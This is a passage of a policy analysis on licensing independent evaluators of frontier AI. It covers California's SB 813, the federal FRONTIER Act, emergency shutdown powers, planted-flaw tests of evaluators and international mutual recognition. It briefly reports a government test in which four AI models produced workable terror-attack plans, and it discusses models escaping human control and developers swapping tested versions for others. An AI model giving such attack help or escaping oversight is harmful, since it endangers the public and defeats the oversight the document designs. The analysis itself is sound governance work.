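From 2013, experts from other countries and the European Commission joined national officials in assessing notified bodies. A 2017 regulation required unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and made every notified body apply again under stricter rules. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had approval. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications for new certificates, and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of some devices, so in March 2023 it extended the deadlines to the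 end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others.

The EU went from having too many weakly supervised certifiers of medical devices to having too few strict ones. It made the shortage worse by tightening the rules for devices and certifiers at the same time, which left fewer certifiers with more work on each application. An AI regulator could avoid some of this shortage by giving new evaluators provisional licences, inspecting all their early work, and raising the requirements in stages.

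A developer could give Alder one version of Heron to test and sell another, just as PIP had approval for one silicone and used a different one. A review of the developer's procedures wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to arrive unannounced and check that the version in use matches the one Alder tested.

### A minimum set of checks

No single authority would have to do all of this checking, because several existing organisations could take on parts of it.

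| Check | Reasonable minimum | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of files | A third of each year's evaluations, chosen at random after the evaluators lock the files, plus any that raise concerns | A public inspectorate, or a non-profit with legal powers |
| Planted flaws | Ten blind tests a year for each evaluator, including some clean models | A government testing institute, with the developer's help |
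| Repeat evaluation | Raw data reanalysed for every inspected file, and one in five evaluations repeated with a different method | A second evaluator that the inspectorate assigns |
| Version check | At least one surprise visit a year to each developer | The inspectorate, with a legal right of entry |
| Penalties | A published scale, from a repeat at the evaluator's expense to loss of licence | The licensing authority, with appeal to a court |
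| Replacement | A second evaluator ready to take over in every specialism | The licensing authority |

The government institute shouldn't plant flaws for evaluators if it competes with them for the same work, since it would be grading its rivals. It should also take the tests itself, with another country's institute planting the flaws. If Alder and Birch regularly check each other, each may go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment, as the big audit firms perhaps did before 2002. With three or more evaluators, the inspectorate can ensure that no two check each other.

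The item in the last row is the hardest to provide. If only one organisation can competently judge whether a model could escape human control, the authority will depend on it as OSHA depended on UL. Until a second such organisation exists, the authority would do better to inspect all of the first one's work than to rely on the threat of closure.

Somebody must also check the inspectorate, or the falling fault rates it reports will be as hard to interpret as the PCAOB's. The inspectorate could publish how many planted flaws each evaluator found, how many false alarms it raised and what the inspectors concluded from its files. A legislature's own auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office, could then reopen a few inspections each year. It could also add files with deliberate mistakes to the ones the inspectors review and count how many they notice.

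## How do current laws and bills divide the work?

California law sets out who can become an official evaluator of AI, but it doesn't require developers to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028, but its law has few rules on who may do them. A bill in Congress would require regular assessments by licensed evaluators and let the Commerce Department stop a model in an emergency. Both California's law and the federal bill let developers choose their evaluator, as New York drivers choose the garage that inspects their car.

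### California's official evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how an auditor can become a designated IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests, measures and methods they propose to use. The agency sets criteria for evaluators but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so Alder and Birch could in principle both become IVOs even if Alder would let Heron raise a novice's chance of success by five percentage points and Birch would allow ten.

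A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of auditors that check whether AI systems comply with state law. It sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. A registered auditor might check that Heron's developer has the internal controls that state law requires, while an IVO might judge whether Heron could help someone make a weapon. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to do both kinds of work.

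SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws (Executive Order N-9-26). If the agency instead finished its criteria on the last permitted day and designated an IVO at once, that IVO's first annual report would arrive in January 2029 at the earliest.

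An IVO must be free of the developer's control. It may charge the developer market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. These rules would prevent Alder from taking a $2 million fee payable only if Heron passed, but they would still allow a developer to pay a flat $2 million and then give eight more contracts to an evaluator that had pleased it, which is how Birch makes its money.

The annual report covers an IVO's methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to include how many models the IVO failed. The agency must decide what justifies suspending or dropping an IVO, such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity, but the law doesn't require anyone to inspect IVOs' files or test IVOs by giving them models with planted flaws.

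The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may stop one another from tailoring the criteria to a single company, but all their employers would benefit from criteria that a lenient evaluator could meet.

### The liability shield that California dropped

SB 813 once offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models and withdraw certificates from any that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the law would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care.

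This protection depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened. If Alder had withdrawn Heron's certificate in June, the developer would have lost the presumption for an injury in July but kept it for one in May. A certifier would therefore have had power over the developer, and the developer would have had a strong reason to choose a certifier unlikely to withdraw its certificate.

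Legislators later gave the job to a new commission, and then to the existing agency. They also removed the certificates and the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court weighs it along with the other evidence. Developers therefore gain less from an audit and will probably be slower to volunteer for one, but a lenient audit also does less harm to victims. A bill in Ohio would still give verified developers the presumption.

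### What California's experts proposed in November

Newsom's September order also led to a group of four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the idea of regulatory markets. The proposals before them included mandatory embedded evaluators, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18, but none will bind a developer unless the legislature acts.

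California would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. Developers would have to undergo this verification during training, development and release.

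The experts were more cautious about who should choose the evaluator. CalMatters reports that they want the state to consider assigning evaluations itself. It also lists the following proposals:

- The state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence or technical expertise.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days now.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and government could limit the use of AI to design AI.
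- A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to a $2 million evaluation. That would hardly matter for a compulsory evaluation, but it would slightly discourage a developer from commissioning a second one.

An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

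This time the incoming governor has shown more interest. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. He mentioned incident reporting and shutdown powers in his statement to CalMatters, so it is less clear how much of the licensing plan he will pursue. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7.

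### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but the state has not yet decided much about who should do them. Firms without a state licence will do the early audits, and buyers will have little official guidance on whether a firm that is good at checking company procedures can also judge a biology trial. In California, by contrast, IVOs will have official status but may have few clients.

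Connecticut is trying a pilot with up to five IVOs. Five is enough to learn something about competition if the state compares their work. It could give all five the same altered copies of Heron, some with planted flaws and some without, and publish how many planted flaws each one found and how many false alarms it raised. If each IVO only works for its own clients, the state will learn whether developers like the service, but much less about its quality.

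Virginia has chosen to study the idea first. The delay will be harmful if developers release dangerous models in the meantime, but Virginia may learn from the other states' mistakes.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal proposal for licensed evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it supplies legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, the broader draft they had released in June.

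The bill went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no action since. Like Gottheimer's bill, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

Its duties grow with the size of the developer.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
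| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

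Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

A developer has to exceed both amounts to move up a tier. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would be in the lowest tier and would need neither an audit nor an IVO. If it used its models only internally, it wouldn't have to publish reports on them either. The bill lets the government raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if researchers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

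In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which must meet the government's minimum requirements. The IVO judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If Heron's framework called for a three-day test and the developer ran one, the auditor would be satisfied, but the IVO could still find three days too short.

### Hiring and licensing an IVO

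A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs with advice from expert panels. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Because each applicant would propose its own methods, IVOs could compete with different ones, as Hadfield and Freedman want.

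Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its IVO. The bill forbids the developer and its yearly auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bans audit fees that depend on the result. It leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one after a bad report.

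The developer would find it much harder to hide the report. The IVO would send it to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal officials, or state attorneys general who had signed up to receive reports, could challenge excessive redactions. The IVO would have a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which today's evaluators get only by agreement. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access.

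The rules on losing a licence push IVOs to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if nobody had been hurt. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had ignored them. But Birch might protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every model, and a developer that received 80 recommendations would struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

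This threat works only if somebody rechecks the IVO's work. The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it doesn't set a minimum number of these assessments or require a different IVO to do them.

Lawsuits would add almost nothing, because after a catastrophe victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was merely reckless would be immune. The immunity would help IVOs assess the most dangerous models without risking bankruptcy, as Brundage and colleagues hope, but it would also protect IVOs that don't follow good practice.

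The compulsory assessments wouldn't begin until a year after the government licensed its first IVO with room for a client, so developers wouldn't be required to get an assessment that nobody could provide. But a licensing backlog like OSHA's would postpone the requirement. And because a single licensed IVO would be enough to start the one-year wait, every very large developer might have to hire the same firm.

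GAO would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. These reports could give early warning of another UL. The bill doesn't require GAO to find out which IVOs are good at detecting danger.

### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits exceed its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Heron would pass if Birch valued its benefits at $3 billion a year but fail if Alder valued them at only $800 million, even though both agree about the danger.

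Congress would thus leave a large political choice to the IVOs and to the official who approves their plans. The test can also permit carelessness. Heron would pass on Birch's figures even if its developer refused to pay for a cheap safeguard that removed most of the danger. The Under Secretary could reduce both problems by setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by acting with little human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or by escaping control. Help with a weapon counts only if the same help isn't publicly available.

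In spring 2026, GAO covertly asked four popular AI models for help with terrorist attacks. Within 12 hours, each had produced a plan for either a vehicle bomb or a drone attack on the power grid, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Outside experts confirmed the plans were workable. An IVO with the same findings would probably have to conclude that they didn't show a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, because conventional bombs and drones aren't on the Act's list of weapons.

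### Stopping a model for 45 days

Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one used only inside the company that developed it. This power would cover developers in every tier.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the evidence and show that it supported the order. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for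 up to ten years.

The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the government cut off access to Claude Fable 5, it showed almost none of its evidence. If it issued a similar order under this bill, Anthropic would have a right to see what the Secretary had relied on. But the government might avoid the procedure by citing a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

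California's proposal would let officials issue an order only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

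The two plans differ most on the role of courts. In California, a developer could immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Under the federal bill, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. A mistaken federal order could therefore keep Heron off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. Early review is also risky, because a judge with two days to decide might believe the developer's experts and allow the release of a dangerous model.

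The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one could also cause trouble. Read literally, it would let the Secretary suspend a model with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, because the risk exists today. A court might instead decide that Congress meant a disaster about to happen. Few models would then qualify, and the Secretary would have no way under the bill to stop one that was dangerous but not about to cause harm.

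### The main schemes compared

| | SB 813 (California law) | November recommendations (California proposal) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The state sets criteria for evaluators, but no safety limit for models | The state | Congress sets a broad test, Commerce adds minimum requirements, and IVOs propose methods |
| Who approves evaluators? | Government Operations Agency | The state | Under Secretary of Commerce |
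| Who selects and pays them? | The developer | The developer pays, but the state might select | The developer hires them |
| Is evaluation compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes, for very large developers; large ones need only the yearly compliance audit |
| What does a pass do? | It may help a little in court | It shows that the developer meets the state's standards | It meets the duty to undergo assessment, but gives no protection from lawsuits |
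| What does a failure do? | Nothing automatic | Regulators see the full findings | The developer must respond and publish a redacted report |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody, under this law | State officials, in an emergency | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

### What happens if Heron fails?

Suppose Alder finds that a determined novice can bypass Heron's safeguards and get substantial help with a biological weapon. Alder recommends three months of extra work, but the developer thinks Alder is wrong.

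California's SB 813 doesn't require the developer to tell the state or the public what Alder found. The developer can set the report aside, keep selling Heron and ask Birch for a second opinion. If somebody later sues, a court might see Alder's report, which gives a cautious developer a reason not to commission one. Signing the White House Accord would add little, since the finding could go no further than the developer's own board.

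In Illinois, a large developer couldn't have avoided the audit. But unless the state adds rules about who qualifies, a developer that disliked Alder's conclusion could look for a more sympathetic auditor the following year.

If California adopted the November recommendations, regulators would receive Alder's full findings and could stop Heron at once if the evidence of imminent catastrophe was compelling. If it wasn't, the result would depend on penalties that legislators haven't yet written.

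The federal bill has the most detailed procedure:

1. Alder sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer on the same day.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells Alder in writing what it will do.
3. Within another seven days, Alder says whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the developer gives the Under Secretary its response with Alder's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report.

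Heron can stay on sale throughout. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or failing to publish, but doesn't itself require them to adopt an IVO's recommendations. A developer could publish Alder's criticism, explain why it disagrees and carry on, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required more.

Even the fine for hiding the report might not deter the largest companies. A developer with just over $5 billion in revenue over three years, the minimum for the top tier, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so a $1 million fine would hurt. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, and the fine would be less than 1% of that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order publication, which such a company would find harder to ignore.

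If Alder thinks the risk is imminent, it must refer Heron to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue an emergency order but doesn't have to, and the bill doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act. State attorneys general who had signed up would also see the referral. They could sue over broken reporting duties but couldn't use the Secretary's emergency power.

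In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office could order a withdrawal without first showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

### The arguments over these provisions

Supporters of compulsory verification argue mainly that developers shouldn't judge their own safety. Rob Reich, one of California's four advisers, said that a developer's staff cafeteria faces more oversight than its models. His comparison shows how little government requires, but models are harder to inspect than kitchens because evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities.

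Newsroom America quotes several organisations that want California to act soon. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage founded, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, called the recommendations a detailed roadmap. Fathom, which takes no corporate donations, also describes the FRONTIER Act as the first federal blueprint for independent verification. Anthropic told CalMatters that it was encouraged to see the state's report advance the discussion of independent evaluation. METR already has wide access at Anthropic, so compulsory access would probably change less there than at some competitors.

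Critics of private verification, such as Scholl, object that evaluators depend on developers for business. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act removes that dependence. One remedy would be for the state to assign evaluators to developers.

As another remedy, the Under Secretary could limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer, but this would be hard to combine with competition. Suppose five developers reached the top tier, each hired one IVO at the same price, and the limit was 25%. An IVO with no other income would need at least four of the five contracts, so only one IVO could meet the limit. To keep several IVOs in business, the government would have to make each developer hire more than one, or the IVOs would need other income, such as public grants or work for companies that use AI.

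## Should states and countries run different systems or share one?

California, Illinois, Connecticut and Congress have each chosen or proposed a different way to get frontier AI evaluated. This variety is useful if governments learn from each other's results and developers can't avoid the stricter places.

### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The economist Wallace Oates made a similar case in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). When nobody knows which policy works best, several states can try different ones at once and the rest can copy the most successful one, while a national government that imposes a single policy learns only about that policy.

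The weakness of this argument is that a state pays for its own experiment while every other state gets the result for free. Suppose a trial of a new way to choose AI evaluators costs $10 million, and the result is worth $8 million to each of five states. Together the states would gain $30 million after the cost of the trial, but a state that paid for it alone would lose $2 million.

Steven Callander and Bård Harstad showed in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015) that free-riding also affects which policies states try. In their model, each state wants its neighbours to experiment too, because it can copy them if its own policy fails. But if its policy would suit the neighbours well, they will wait for the result instead of running their own trial. Each state therefore has a reason to choose a policy that suits its neighbours badly, and the policies end up too different for states to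 learn much from each other.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the central government to let states experiment first and then apply one policy everywhere. A state that wants its policy to become the national one has more reason to try it, and to choose a policy that other states could accept.

Virginia's decision to study the subject first looks like free-riding, though it may just be caution. But states have copied each other more than the model predicts. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors call "closely related". The model also assumes that everyone can see whether an experiment has worked, which is a strong assumption for the evaluation of catastrophic risk.

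### What could the states learn?

A useful policy experiment needs a comparison, an outcome everyone measures the same way, and published results. The pollution experiment in Gujarat had all three.

US states can't easily compare the effects of their policies, because the same few developers serve all of them. If Heron's developer improves its safeguards after an audit in Illinois, people in California will get the better model too, so comparing the two states won't show whether the audit helped.

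The evaluators would be easier to compare. A federal institute could give evaluators in each state the same set of models, some with planted flaws and some without. Suppose evaluators in one state found 70% of the flaws and those in another found 40%. If each group tested 30 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 54 percentage points, so the first group would very likely be better. If each tested only ten, the interval would run from about −12 to 72 points, which is too uncertain to show which group was better.

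California's law doesn't require such a test. Connecticut's pilot is more promising, because one state with several evaluators can compare them even if no other state takes part.

### Does the strictest rule win, or the laxest?

A company that sells the same product everywhere may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its consumers worldwide. California has long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government, and more than a dozen other states have adopted California's limits.

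Developers can also keep a product out of places with strict rules, or release it there later. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new AI model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Suppose Heron would earn $300 million a year in a state that requires a two-month test before release, and $3 billion a year elsewhere. Waiting everywhere would cost the developer about $550 million in lost sales, while waiting only in that state would cost $50 million, so it would probably launch elsewhere first. Other places would benefit from learning about any flaws the test found, but only after people there had used Heron for two months.

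There is also evidence that companies seek out lenient regulators. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, changed its type of charter, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

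A race to the bottom is more likely when companies can choose their regulator than when a rule applies wherever a product is sold. Countrywide could change its regulator and keep its customers. Heron's developer could do the same by moving if a state's rule applied only to companies based there. If the rule applied to anyone who sold Heron in the state, the developer could avoid it only by giving up its customers there.

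States have also weakened or dropped AI legislation for reasons other than fear of losing developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill on frontier AI that passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House came out against it. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one while the developer xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

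Even if no developer moves, a strict state can't fully protect its residents, because someone who gets help from Heron in a lenient country could release a pathogen that spreads to a strict one. The usual economic case for local choice, which Oates did much to develop, assumes that a policy mostly affects the people who chose it. That assumption is roughly true for Heron's medical advice in a state's own hospitals, but not for a biological attack.

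### Should federal law override the states?

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks (including test results), outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

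The clause has four exceptions. States could still:

- enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI
- protect minors
- set rules for the AI that state governments buy and use.

Illinois would probably lose its mandatory audits before the first one took place in 2028. California could probably keep its official status for evaluators, since the law doesn't require developers to hire one. It could also refuse to buy Heron for state agencies unless such an evaluator had approved it. The emergency shutdown power that California's advisers recommended falls outside the three areas too, so it might survive.

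Supporters of an override want companies to face one set of rules. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Rep. Erin Houchin warns against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA argued that conflicting rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave strict states.

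The figures behind this argument have little bearing on frontier AI. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover AI in general, while the FRONTIER Act concerns only the companies that train the largest models. State frontier laws place their heaviest duties on the largest of these companies, which can afford lawyers in several states.

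A better argument for uniformity is the shortage of evaluators. If four states each required a separate evaluation of the same 30 models a year, evaluators would have to do 120 evaluations instead of 30. But states could avoid most of this repetition by accepting the same test results while still setting their own limits.

Opponents of an override say it would restrict states' ability to act while the technology is changing. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The override in the July bill has no end date. Fiefia does accept that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight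 Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors may be about to concede this point. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive, but she hasn't released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, federal law might require an assessment every six months by an evaluator the developer chooses, while a state requires one every year by an evaluator the state assigns. The state's evaluations would be less frequent but more independent, and a court might have to decide whether that makes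 the state law more protective.

The July bill would impose a national system before the states had any results, the reverse of the order that Callander and Harstad recommend. But waiting for a useful comparison of state systems would probably delay a national one until at least 2029. A federal minimum that states could exceed would give some protection now and let experiments continue, although states could test only stricter rules, not cheaper ones that might work as well.

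US rules on car exhaust are a compromise between separate systems and a shared one. Federal law lets California ask permission to set its own limits, and other states may adopt California's limits but not create a third set. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards, and regulators can compare them. But the arrangement depends on continued federal support, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions.

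### Can one country rely on another's test?

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or certificates. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the agreement had little effect until 2017. American and European officials first had to assess each other's inspectorates, and the FDA approved the last of the EU countries' inspectorates in July 2019. The United States and the EU still decide separately which drugs to allow.

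The same division would suit frontier AI. Suppose a British trial finds that Heron raises novices' success at a stand-in task by seven percentage points. Suppose also that Britain allows an increase of up to ten points and Canada allows up to five. Canada would have to accept Britain's limit if it recognised the British certificate, but if it recognised only the trial, it could refuse Heron without paying to repeat it.

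Recognising other countries' certificates also encourages developers to shop across borders for a lenient evaluator. Suppose evaluators in five countries each had an independent 30% chance of passing a dangerous model, and a pass in one country opened all five markets. A developer that tried each in turn would have an 83% chance of getting the model passed. Europe's system for certifying medical devices had this weakness.

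Relying on another country's certification can also spread that country's mistakes. European regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two of the aircraft crashed, they did their own review and cleared the MAX about two months after the FAA did. A country that accepts foreign tests of Heron should therefore keep enough experts to recheck some of those tests.

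Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators operate worldwide, with a licence from each government whose market they serve. A government could align its requirements with other countries' to attract these firms, or set different ones and probably pay more. Small countries would benefit most, because they could license a firm instead of building a biology laboratory. But if that firm's tests failed to detect a danger, every country that relied on them would miss it too, and a small country that revoked the firm's licence might find no replacement.

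### Joint tests and certified countries

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, in which the institutes gave two freely downloadable models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered five categories, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI judge scored the answers.

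The institutes found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that the AI judge's reliability varied too. They concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers. A country where people speak Kiswahili therefore can't assume Heron is safe just because it passed in English.

Taking part in these exercises doesn't enable a country to test models on its own. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya designed tasks but has no record of running the models. To check someone else's result, an institute must be able to run the test again, which takes computing power and access to the model. The second exercise avoided the access problem by using models that anybody could download, but the developer of an unreleased Heron would have to agree to give access or be compelled by law.

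Countries could instead check each other's systems of oversight. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. Countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Each government would choose its own methods, so a licensed market and a single public agency could both qualify.

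Aviation shows that this kind of pressure can work. In January 2014 the FAA decided that India's aviation authority didn't meet international standards. Indian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in April 2015. But Indian airlines badly wanted access to the US market. If the United States failed an AI assessment, other countries would have to give up products built on most of the leading models, and few would be willing to.

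### What nearly 30 countries asked for

On September 21, 2026, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement signed by the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, but the United States and China did not join, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

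The statement calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access. It calls on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that all regions have access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

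The statement doesn't specify who would make testing mandatory, choose the evaluators or stop a model that failed. The proposed institution could convene governments, but the text gives it no power to issue orders. The signatories' influence comes mainly from their customers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic power to persuade developers to follow such rules. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international system will be very hard to create before the United States has its own.

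A smaller group of countries could still begin by relying on each other's tests. They would have to share the following.

| What countries must share | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A way to identify the exact model and its safeguards | A country relies on a test of one version of Heron while its residents use another |
| A definition of the danger and the conditions of the test | A test in English, without laboratory tools, leaves out how people will really use Heron |
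| Scoring rules and raw results | The same run looks safe or dangerous depending on how the evaluator counts cheating |
| Checks on evaluators, including the same planted flaws | A weak evaluator in one country becomes every country's evaluator |
| Permission to pass on confidential findings and repeat the test | The second country has to take the first one's word for it |
| A prompt warning when an evaluator withdraws a result | Heron stays on sale abroad after its test has proved wrong |

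The fifth row is probably the hardest, because developers want to protect their secrets and governments their weapons research. In September the White House reportedly asked for a delay in giving Britain's institute access, so even a close ally can't count on such sharing. Countries can set their own limits on acceptable risk, burdens of proof and penalties.
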